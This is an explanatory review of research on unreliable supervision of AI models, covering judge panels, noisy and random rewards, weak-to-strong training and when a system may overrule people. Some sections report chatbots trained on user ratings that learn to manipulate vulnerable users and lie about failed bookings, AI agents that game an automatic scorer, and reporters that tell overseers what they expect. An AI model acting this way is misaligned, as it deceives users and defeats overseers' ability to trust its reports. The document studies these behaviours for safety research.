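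With three or more possible answers, the method can in principle recover the models' reliabilities even if every model is usually wrong, because correct models agree and independent errors are spread over several answers. It can therefore tell honest annotators from consistent liars, but only if the models' errors are independent. If all the models give the same wrong answer, that answer will appear correct. The method leaves unanimous questions out of its fitting because they don't show which models are more reliable. Rozza and colleagues also tried adding a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts a group of models at once, but kept the independent version as the default.

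A third approach leaves the panel's decision alone and estimates how risky it is. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combine three signals for each item:

- **Uncertainty** is high when the panel's average preference is close to an even split.
- **Mismatch** is high when judges are unsure, or when their confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict.
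- **Sensitivity** is high when the preference shifts after a change in the order of the answers or the grading instructions.

The method converts each signal to a percentile z, using other unlabelled items for comparison, and calculates

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

An item at the 90th percentile on one signal and the 50th on the other two has a risk of 0.71, higher than the plain average of 0.63, so one strong warning raises the risk more than it would raise a plain average.

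A 17-judge panel disagreed with the human choice 34% of the time on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, it disagreed 19.5% of the time. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the error rate fell from 23% to 6%. The risk scores had a slightly higher AUC than simpler measures on Chatbot Arena (0.70 against 0.67) and the same AUC on MMLU (0.79).

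Ba and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty signal misses errors that judges confidently agree on. The sensitivity signal can catch some of these, such as those caused by a shared preference for whichever answer comes first. If the judges still confidently agree on an error after the answers are reordered and the instructions are changed, it will get a low risk score.

Omissions may be errors that AI judges tend to miss together. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs for a judge of AI-written clinical notes. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from correct versions, where 0.5 is chance. For notes with a fact missing, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. A panel built from these designs could easily approve an incomplete note unanimously.

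### An alarm that needs only the counts

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a test that makes no assumption about how judges' errors are related. The test checks whether any possible answer key would make every judge as accurate as the user requires. If none would, at least one judge falls short.

Suppose two judges grade the same ten chatbot-written X-ray reports for the hospital. One passes nine and the other passes three. The hospital requires each judge to be right on more than half of the good reports and more than half of the bad ones, but nobody knows how many reports are good.

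1. The lenient judge can meet the requirement only if at least nine reports are good. With eight good ones, it would have to reject both bad ones, so it could pass no more than eight.
2. The strict judge can meet it only if at most five are good. With six good ones, it would have to pass at least four.
3. No number is both at least nine and at most five, so at least one judge fails.

More generally, suppose each judge must be right on more than a fraction t of the good reports and more than a fraction t of the bad ones. If the judges meet this requirement, the numbers they pass out of Q reports will differ by less than (1 − t)Q. In this example the limit is 5, and the judges differ by 6. With 1,000 reports and a required accuracy of 80%, the alarm would go off only if the counts differed by at least 200.

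The alarm is more sensitive if it counts agreements report by report instead of comparing totals. Suppose two judges each pass five of the ten reports but never pass the same one. Their totals are identical, but on every report one of the two must be wrong, so they make ten errors between them. Two judges that met the requirement would make at most four errors each, or eight in total, so at least one of these judges does not meet it.

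Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) demonstrates the method on 25 comparisons of chatbot replies. GPT-4 preferred the second reply 18 times, while a panel of the benchmark's human creators preferred it only 10 times and called 10 comparisons ties. Corrada-Emmanuel calculated that these totals would set off the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%. When scored against the majority vote of other human experts, GPT-4 was right on about 14% of the ties and the human panel on 25% of the comparisons that the first reply had won, both well below 46%.

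The alarm can't identify the faulty judge. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what is burning. In the hospital's case, the strict judge is at fault if nine or ten reports are good, the lenient one if five or fewer are, and both if the number is in between. The alarm has no false positives as long as each item has a right answer, which matters of taste may not have.

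It also can't detect when judges agree on something false. If both of the hospital's judges had passed the same nine of the ten reports, the counts would be consistent with both judges being perfectly accurate, even if only one report was good.

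## Whether a model in training can tell good labels from bad

So far, a person or program outside the model has checked the labels. Training adjusts the model to fit the labels or rewards it receives, whether or not the supervisor looked at anything. The model might still come to discount a bad supervisor, but that could mean three things.

Suppose the hospital trains a model on scans labelled by the looker and the guesser, with the annotator's name on every label. If the guesser's past labels never helped the model predict anything, the model could learn less from new labels with the guesser's name on them.

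The model could also detect that a label conflicts with what it has already learned. If it can recognise fractures, it could detect the conflict when a bone broken in two is labelled "no fracture", even without the annotator's name or history.

Alternatively, the model could represent that the supervisor did not look. Error rates alone can't reveal this, but a model that represented it would expect a trainee who examines every scan to catch the obvious fractures, and a skilled annotator who guesses half the labels to miss some of them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though some of the results below are relevant.

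### Trust in children

By about the age of four, children use people's track records to decide whom to believe. In a typical experiment, one adult calls a ball a ball and another calls it a shoe, and then each gives a different name to an object the child has never seen. Most children adopt the accurate adult's word.

In 2012, Shafto and colleagues modelled this as Bayesian inference about whether an informant knows the answer and whether the informant wants to help. A simplified version applies to the hospital. Suppose an unknown annotator is equally likely to be the looker (right 90% of the time), a coin-tosser (50%) or the liar (10%). After three wrong labels, there is an 85% chance that the annotator is the liar and a 15% chance that it is the coin-tosser, so the learner should believe the opposite of the next label. After two right and two wrong, the annotator is probably the coin-tosser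 (79%), so the learner should ignore the next label.

Shafto and colleagues also used their model to explain why four-year-olds do better than three-year-olds. In the model, children at the two ages start with different assumptions about how helpful people are.

### Random tags that acquire a reputation

Ordinary language-model training includes no step for estimating which sources are reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model learns to do so anyway.

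The experiment used facts about 4,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias. A definition linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" is the alias. Questions used only the alias, so the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions and questions were separate documents, and the model had to connect them.

The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. In stage one, definitions with one tag always fitted the answers to the questions, and definitions with another tag never did. Stage two introduced new people and contained only definitions, so the model could use only the tag to tell whether a definition was worth using.

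| Share of people | Stage | Tag on the definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | One | Useful | Answers fit the definition |
| 25% | One | Misleading | Answers contradict the definition |
| 10% | One | No definition | Yes |
| 10% | One | No definition, real names kept | Yes |
| 8% | Two | Useful | None |
| 8% | Two | Misleading | None |
| 8% | Two | Never seen before | None |
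| 6% | Neither | No definition | None |

After stage two, the model answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the useful tag. The researchers call the differences "small but significant". They averaged the main result over 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groupings of the people, so the model's existing associations with a particular string could not explain the result. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

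The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce both about equally well. The only difference was how much it used each kind to answer questions. Stage two had no questions, so using one kind more than the other did not reduce the loss there.

The model passed this test of using a track record, but one result was odd. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the never-seen tag than on those with the useful tag. If it had simply learned to trust the useful tag, it should have done the reverse. The researchers have no explanation for this result, which appeared only in the two-stage version. When they mixed all the data into a single stage, the model did better on definitions with the useful tag.

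They also varied how reliable the tags were in stage one. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike, and it treated them more differently as they became more reliable. At 95%, a false definition with the good tag influenced the model's answers more than a true definition with the bad tag, even though the training questions about those same people contradicted the false definition.

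The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image network trained on grids of handwritten digits. All these datasets were artificial, so it isn't clear how much the effect matters in real training data, where a source's reliability is rarely so consistent.

### Does the model know which source it distrusts?

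One possible mechanism is gradient alignment. Each training step moves the model's parameters in a direction that makes some text more likely. After stage one, the direction for a definition was more similar to the direction for questions about the same person when the definition had the useful tag than when it had the misleading tag, even for people the model had not trained on yet. Learning a definition with the useful tag therefore also improved the answers. The effect weakened when the researchers used larger batches of text for each step, as the theory predicts, but the model's overall accuracy also fell.

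Alternatively, the model might store a record of each definition's source and use it to discount the bad source when it answers. The researchers tested this by training a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had come with the definition. The classifier failed with the usual word order, even though the model had learned less from the bad source. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the model can store such a record, but it doesn't need one to learn less from the bad source.

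Models keep some information about how they learned things. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025) describes training models on several datasets in a known order. Simple classifiers could then distinguish facts learned early from facts learned late with about 90% accuracy. When a model learned a fact is very different from whether the supervisor had checked it, but both concern the training process rather than the subject of the text.

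Real data has no random tags, but annotators who write text leave traces in it. Geva, Goldberg and Berant found in 2019 that models could recognise the most productive crowd workers from the examples they had written. Telling a model who wrote each example improved its accuracy, and models often did worse on examples from workers who had written none of the training data. So a model can identify an annotator even when the label doesn't name them. It would still need some evidence that this annotator was careless, such as the questions in stage one.

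### Following a reliable annotation too far

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, studied what happens when a source that has always been right starts to be wrong. They trained three open-weight models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that had "(Reward: 5)" next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. The training labels were always right.

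When the "(Reward: 5)" note was moved to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose it on 12% to 16%. A nonsense note, "(Florp: 5)", worked as well as "(Reward: 5)", so the models had learned from the note's track record in training rather than from the meaning of "reward".

How strongly a model followed the note depended on how reliable it had been in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-8B gave these results, averaged over three runs:

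| How often the note marked the right option in training | Accuracy with no note | Follows a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 86.0% | 94.6% |

On mathematics questions, where Jia and Wu tested more levels, the models switched to following the note when it was right about 86% to 94% of the time. When the note was right only half the time, the models' own accuracy was 81% to 87%. So they switched at around the point where copying the note became more accurate than working out the answer, as a sensible learner would. Jia and Wu suggest instead that the models may have switched because "pick the marked option" is an easier rule to learn.

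Either way, the models did not check the note against their own knowledge. Without a note, they still answered 72% to 78% of the commonsense questions correctly, so they could have detected many of the conflicts. Telling Qwen3 and Gemma to ignore the note made almost no difference. Qwen3 still followed it on 97% of the questions, and Gemma on 100%. On the mathematics questions, models trained with a perfect note also lost much of their own ability, scoring only 32% to 41% without it.

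Training may not have created the whole tendency to follow misleading notes. A Qwen3 model trained on general instructions, with no notes, followed a misleading note on about 60% of questions. Training on questions without notes may suppress a tendency the model already had.

### Wrong labels in the prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Researchers can easily use it to study conflicts between labels and what the model already knows, by mislabelling the examples.

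Early results were mixed. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy, so the models apparently relied little on the labels. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa. Only the largest models could learn to follow the reversal.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversal with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 90.4% of short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Eight correctly labelled examples raised this to 92.5%, and eight reversed ones cut it to 47.4%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas ignoring the reversed labels would have kept accuracy near 90% and fully adopting them would have lowered it to around 10%.

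Krishna Kumar's main evidence that small models cannot flip their labels is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, and no answer can match both. The accuracy figures are better evidence, but it is not entirely clear what the model should have done, since the prompt told it to classify the reviews as positive or negative while the examples reversed those labels.

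Larger models that write out their reasoning behave differently. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 32 labelled reviews from the same collection, with no instructions, to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. They then asked it to label another review, and repeated this for 100 reviews at each level of mislabelling.

| Examples mislabelled | Answers that match the true label | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
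|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

When every label was wrong, the model adopted the reversal almost completely. Its reasoning was longest when 75% were wrong, where most labels contradicted its prior knowledge but the correct quarter didn't fit a simple swap of positive and negative. Length alone doesn't prove that the model detected a conflict, since any puzzle without a neat solution might take longer. The text of the reasoning is more direct evidence. A published example from the 75% condition describes the labels as "really inconsistent if we're looking at sentiment" and raises the possibility that they are reversed.

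DeepSeek-R1 then looks for a hidden rule that would make all the labels right, and ends up guessing that a review is positive if it contains the letter "e" an even number of times. The quoted passages don't mention the possibility that the person who labelled the reviews was careless. DeepSeek-R1 could evidently detect a conflict between the labels and its own knowledge, but in this example it treated the labels as correct and its own reading of the task as mistaken.

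It also deferred to false information. When Marjanović and colleagues gave it 100 factual questions, each with a passage that contained a wrong answer, 78% of its replies contained that answer. One passage placed the Arctic Circle at Oslo. In its reasoning, the model noted that Oslo is much too far south, but it still gave Oslo as the answer because the question was based on the passage. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o often rejected answers that agreed with a false reference. A model can detect a bad label without rejecting it, and whether it rejects the label depends on what it takes its task to be.

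### Rewards from a coin toss

Many recent models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program called a verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If five of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.625, so each right answer's reward is 0.375 above average and each wrong answer's is 0.625 below.

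A verifier can make mistakes too. Write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong answers it rewards and ρ⁻ for the share of right answers it rejects. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Youden's J is the verifier's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, the same quantity used to identify a spammer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In theory, a model trained on rewards with random errors should learn more slowly as J shrinks toward zero, drift in no consistent direction when J is zero, and get worse when J is negative.

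Some experiments fit this well. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With accurate rewards it reached 75.9%. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes J zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the starting model also matters.

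Now suppose the verifier tosses a fair coin for each answer. It rewards half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such rewards carry no information about correctness. The coin tosses don't depend on the answer key, so if someone swapped the key for a different one, the model would produce the same answers, get the same rewards and make the same updates. The model therefore can't learn from these rewards which key is right.

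Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards.

### Where the 21.4 points came from

The gain has to come from the model, the problems or the training procedure. Shao and colleagues attributed it to clipping, a part of the procedure that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can fall as low as 40% or rise as high as 60%. Past either limit, the algorithm cancels updates that would move the probability further away and keeps those that would bring it back.

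For a token with a probability of 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the upper limit never takes effect, while the lower one still pushes the token back up. Over many random rewards, tokens that are already likely become more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing code, and Shao and colleagues argued that clipping strengthened this useful tendency.

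In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping mainly brought out memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Qwen's original training data probably included many of the MATH-500 problems, which is known as contamination.

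They also found that wrapping the problems in the model's official chat format made the untrained model much less accurate. The apparent gains from reinforcement learning mostly took it back to the level it reached without that format.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with 5 or 10 steps each. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. The comparison is imperfect because the true rewards here gave partial credit for close answers, but it is still strong evidence that most of the gain on MATH-500 would not have carried over to new problems.

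A third explanation is that strong models are hard to damage. According to Gupta and Joshi and to Mao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues calculated that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and found gains in models other than Qwen. They argue that an accurate model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have few chances to reward one. This explains why random rewards might do little harm, but it is less clear why they would improve the model.

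### Gains on new problems

Mao and colleagues found that random rewards sometimes help even on newly generated problems, which contamination alone can't explain. They tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have published copies saved at many points in its training, on synthetic arithmetic word problems.

A copy from the end of the main training phase started at 2.5% accuracy. True rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3. A copy from slightly later, after the developers had switched to higher-quality and more task-focused text, started at 13.5%. Random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, and four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%.

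That gain of 26.8 points was the largest average effect of random rewards across twelve copies from the later phase. Only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8.

The researchers then trained an earlier and a later copy on exactly the same saved answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination:

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best run |
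|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In both rows of each pair, the same wrong answers had received rewards by coin flip, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the later copy's larger gains. Those gains must depend on something already in that copy.

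Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and rewarded the answers at random. The score of one copy of OLMo-2 on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so some runs probably happened to strengthen a way of answering that it could already use but rarely did.

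The 68.5% is the highest score from 32 runs, and nobody could have picked out that run without an answer key. Choosing a run by its test score uses information about the correct answers that the random rewards did not contain, so the averages are a fairer guide to what such rewards can do.

The studies suggest that random rewards can amplify whatever a model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that included recalling answers it had seen. For a few copies of OLMo-2, it was apparently a better way of working through problems, and for many other models it was nothing useful. How much clipping contributes is still unsettled. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

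None of these models recognized that its rewards were fabricated. GRPO updates a model on a random reward in the same way as on a correct one, and the experiments gave the models no tag or track record they could use to discount the random rewards.

### What an improvement can prove

A rising training reward is even weaker evidence of good labels than a rising test score. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted the answer key for up to 90% of the training problems. Llama's training reward rose almost identically at every level of corruption, but the model did worse on new maths problems once half the answers were wrong. It was apparently memorising the wrong answers, as image networks memorise random labels.

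A learner can also seriously underrate a supervisor by judging its labels alone, because a bad label can still produce a good reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model's own most common answer to each problem served as the answer key. At the start, only 37% of these answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the most common answer was wrong, most of the model's other answers were also wrong but didn't match it, so the verifier correctly rejected them.

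To find out whether a reward is informative, a developer has to compare it with one that isn't. Gupta and Joshi recommend training the same model with random rewards, and with rewards for correct formatting alone, then testing all the versions on problems newer than the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards reproduced 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained with the answer key, so only 7.7 points could be attributed to the key itself.

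## What a model may do when its supervisor is unreliable

A model with an unreliable supervisor may learn the supervisor's mistakes. It may also learn to give doubtful labels less weight, or find ways to earn approval it doesn't deserve. It could report a label that looks wrong so that a person can check it, if its developers have provided a way to do so.

### Students that outdo their supervisors

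Training rewards a model for matching its labels, so copying the mistakes seems the likeliest outcome. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far this happens:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new items. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best result it could reach (the ceiling).

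They then calculated

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every label, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

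| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The worst results were on the task closest to how developers actually train chatbots.

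The students did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had trained on every label once. But larger students repeated the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

A student can outperform an unreliable supervisor without detecting that it is unreliable. The student may be unable to represent some of the supervisor's errors, as in the example from Li and Cai. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations proposed by theorists, such as stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors. In the simplified setting of *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), the student's error can shrink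 faster than the supervisor's as data grows if the supervisor is poorly tuned and its errors come mostly from chance variation, but not if the supervisor is optimally tuned.

### Predicting what the supervisor will say

Some mistakes are easy for a model to learn. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the security camera will show. People train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases they understand.

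A "direct translator", a reporter that says what the system has inferred about the diamond, would do as well in training as a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, for example because a thief has tampered with the camera, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

Consistent mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, a model that predicts what the annotator will say. If an annotator misses all 60 hairline fractures in a dataset but gets everything else right, a model that reports the truth contradicts 60 labels and the human simulator contradicts none, so training favours the simulator. Random mistakes by an annotator who is usually right don't have this effect, because the true answer is still the best guess at the label.

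Christiano and colleagues suggest making training more forgiving, for example by penalising an answer only if it is clearly worse than an alternative. They also suggest rechecking the few labels that most influence how the reporter answers in confusing cases. But they consider label errors the lesser problem, since training might produce the human simulator even if every label were right.

The larger students tended not to copy mistakes, but this is only weak evidence against this worry. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, whereas their students may have had no existing representation of a small model's errors. The students had also learned from human writing, which contained good answers to many of the tasks.

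### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Developers can encourage a student model to disagree with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The risk is that the student will also keep any misconceptions it is confident about.

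*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the student can answer by itself. The student uses its own answers to those questions and the supervisor's labels for the rest. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this method recovered 15% of the gap on one set of yes-or-no questions. The confidence term recovered −11%, which means it left the student worse than its supervisor.

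A more principled method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong. Suppose a student gives a scan an 80% chance of showing a fracture, and the supervisor labels it "no fracture". If their errors are independent and the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance of a fracture falls to 31%. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, it falls only to 73%, and if the supervisor picks the label by tossing a coin, it stays at 80%.

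A team of AI agents arrived at a version of this method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student from a supervisor an eighth of its size. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% within five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates the supervisor's error rates separately for different kinds of item and combines each label with the student's own prediction.

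The 97% may be too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding. But when the researchers tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be chance. The student's own predictions were too weak in that test to correct many labels.

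### Ignoring the labels altogether

A model can also do without a supervisor's labels and produce its own. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores each set as

α · Σᵢ log Pr(label i | item i, all other labelled items) − number of contradictions

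The probabilities come from the model itself, and α sets their weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The penalty for contradictions rules out sets in which both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are labeled true. Without the penalty, the search may give every item the same label, because identical labels are perfectly predictable.

Take two pairs of claims about harmlessness:

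| Claim | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | True | False |
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | False | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests | True | False | False |
| Cheating on the tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True |

None of the sets contains a contradiction. Set 2 scores badly because its bottom half is hard to predict from its top half. Set 3 is as orderly as set 1, but its labels are reversed, as they would be if every labeler lied. Set 1 scores best only because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means.

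The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps some that lower the score, which helps it escape poor starting points.

Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels were about as accurate as models trained on correct ones:

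| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Check answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |

The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. The ICM-based assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

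### Why a coherent set can be wrong

ICM finds a concept that the model already has, which may not be the one the developer wants. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task indicated that preference.

A model could also label everything consistently using the wrong concept. At the hospital, labels based on the patients' ages would contain no contradictions and be easy to predict from one another.

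Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found this problem in related methods. They didn't test ICM itself, but they did test a method that uses less compute, repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels, and had performed about as well as ICM in previous work. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. On maths problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten points.

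The methods' confidence was little help in detecting failure, because they were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths solutions. Such a failure can go unnoticed if nobody has trusted answers to compare against. Wen, Ankner and colleagues likewise say that people still need to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

### Exploiting approval that is easy to win

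A model trained on users' ratings may learn which users will approve of a bad answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one experiment, only 2% of the users were easily swayed and tended to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it mainly to them and to advise everyone else properly, because that earned the most approval. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change, presumably because they rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour.

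In another experiment, a booking tool failed and the users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Their approval was a fabricated label in the statistical sense, because it depended on the message and carried no further information about the booking.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. So filtering out the most obvious errors can leave a subtler strategy as the best way to earn reward.

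Real users may differ from simulated ones, and a model usually knows much less about a paid annotator than about a user. In a related case from a deployed product, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered users excessively, and later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode doesn't show that the model had learned to single out particular users.

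Capable agents can exploit automatic scoring too. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some agents did so in a way that none of the researchers had predicted. They submitted each of the two possible answers to a test question, left everything else unchanged, and learned the right answer from which score was higher.

### When overruling a person helps

If a model could tell that its supervisor had made a mistake, it might seem best for the model to act on its own judgement. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when this is true. In their model, a person knows what they want and gives orders, but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The chance of ordering action a is proportional to

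e^(Q(a)/β)

where Q(a) is how good the action is for the person and β is how error-prone the person is. With β at 2, someone choosing between actions worth 10 and 8 picks the better one 73% of the time.

The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it has to infer their preferences from their orders. Once it has learned them, it can choose the better action every time, which gains the person an average of 0.54 points per order in this example. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that the best robot always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes.

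That proof assumes the robot can represent everything the person cares about. Suppose a program ranks scans only by how likely they are to show a fracture, and a doctor asks it to move a patient with intact bones to the front because of suspected internal bleeding. The program would treat the request as a mistake. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than if they had always obeyed.

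Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect features missing from a robot's model. Nearly any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so a robot with an adequate model should rarely receive one that it can't explain. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how many it can't explain when it considers each one alone. If there are more than a few, it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should, for now, err on the side of obedience.

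### Mistakes and preferences look alike

The robot could learn from flawed orders because it knew what form the flaws took. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't get this knowledge from behaviour alone. Any behaviour fits any preferences if the person may act on them badly enough. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and choose well, or hate stairs and choose as badly as possible.

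Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Explanations such as "this person wants to do exactly what they did" are probably simpler than any realistic account of human biases. So the learner needs an assumption it can't get from observation, such as that people who say they made a mistake usually did. The annotator who never reports hairline fractures poses the same problem.

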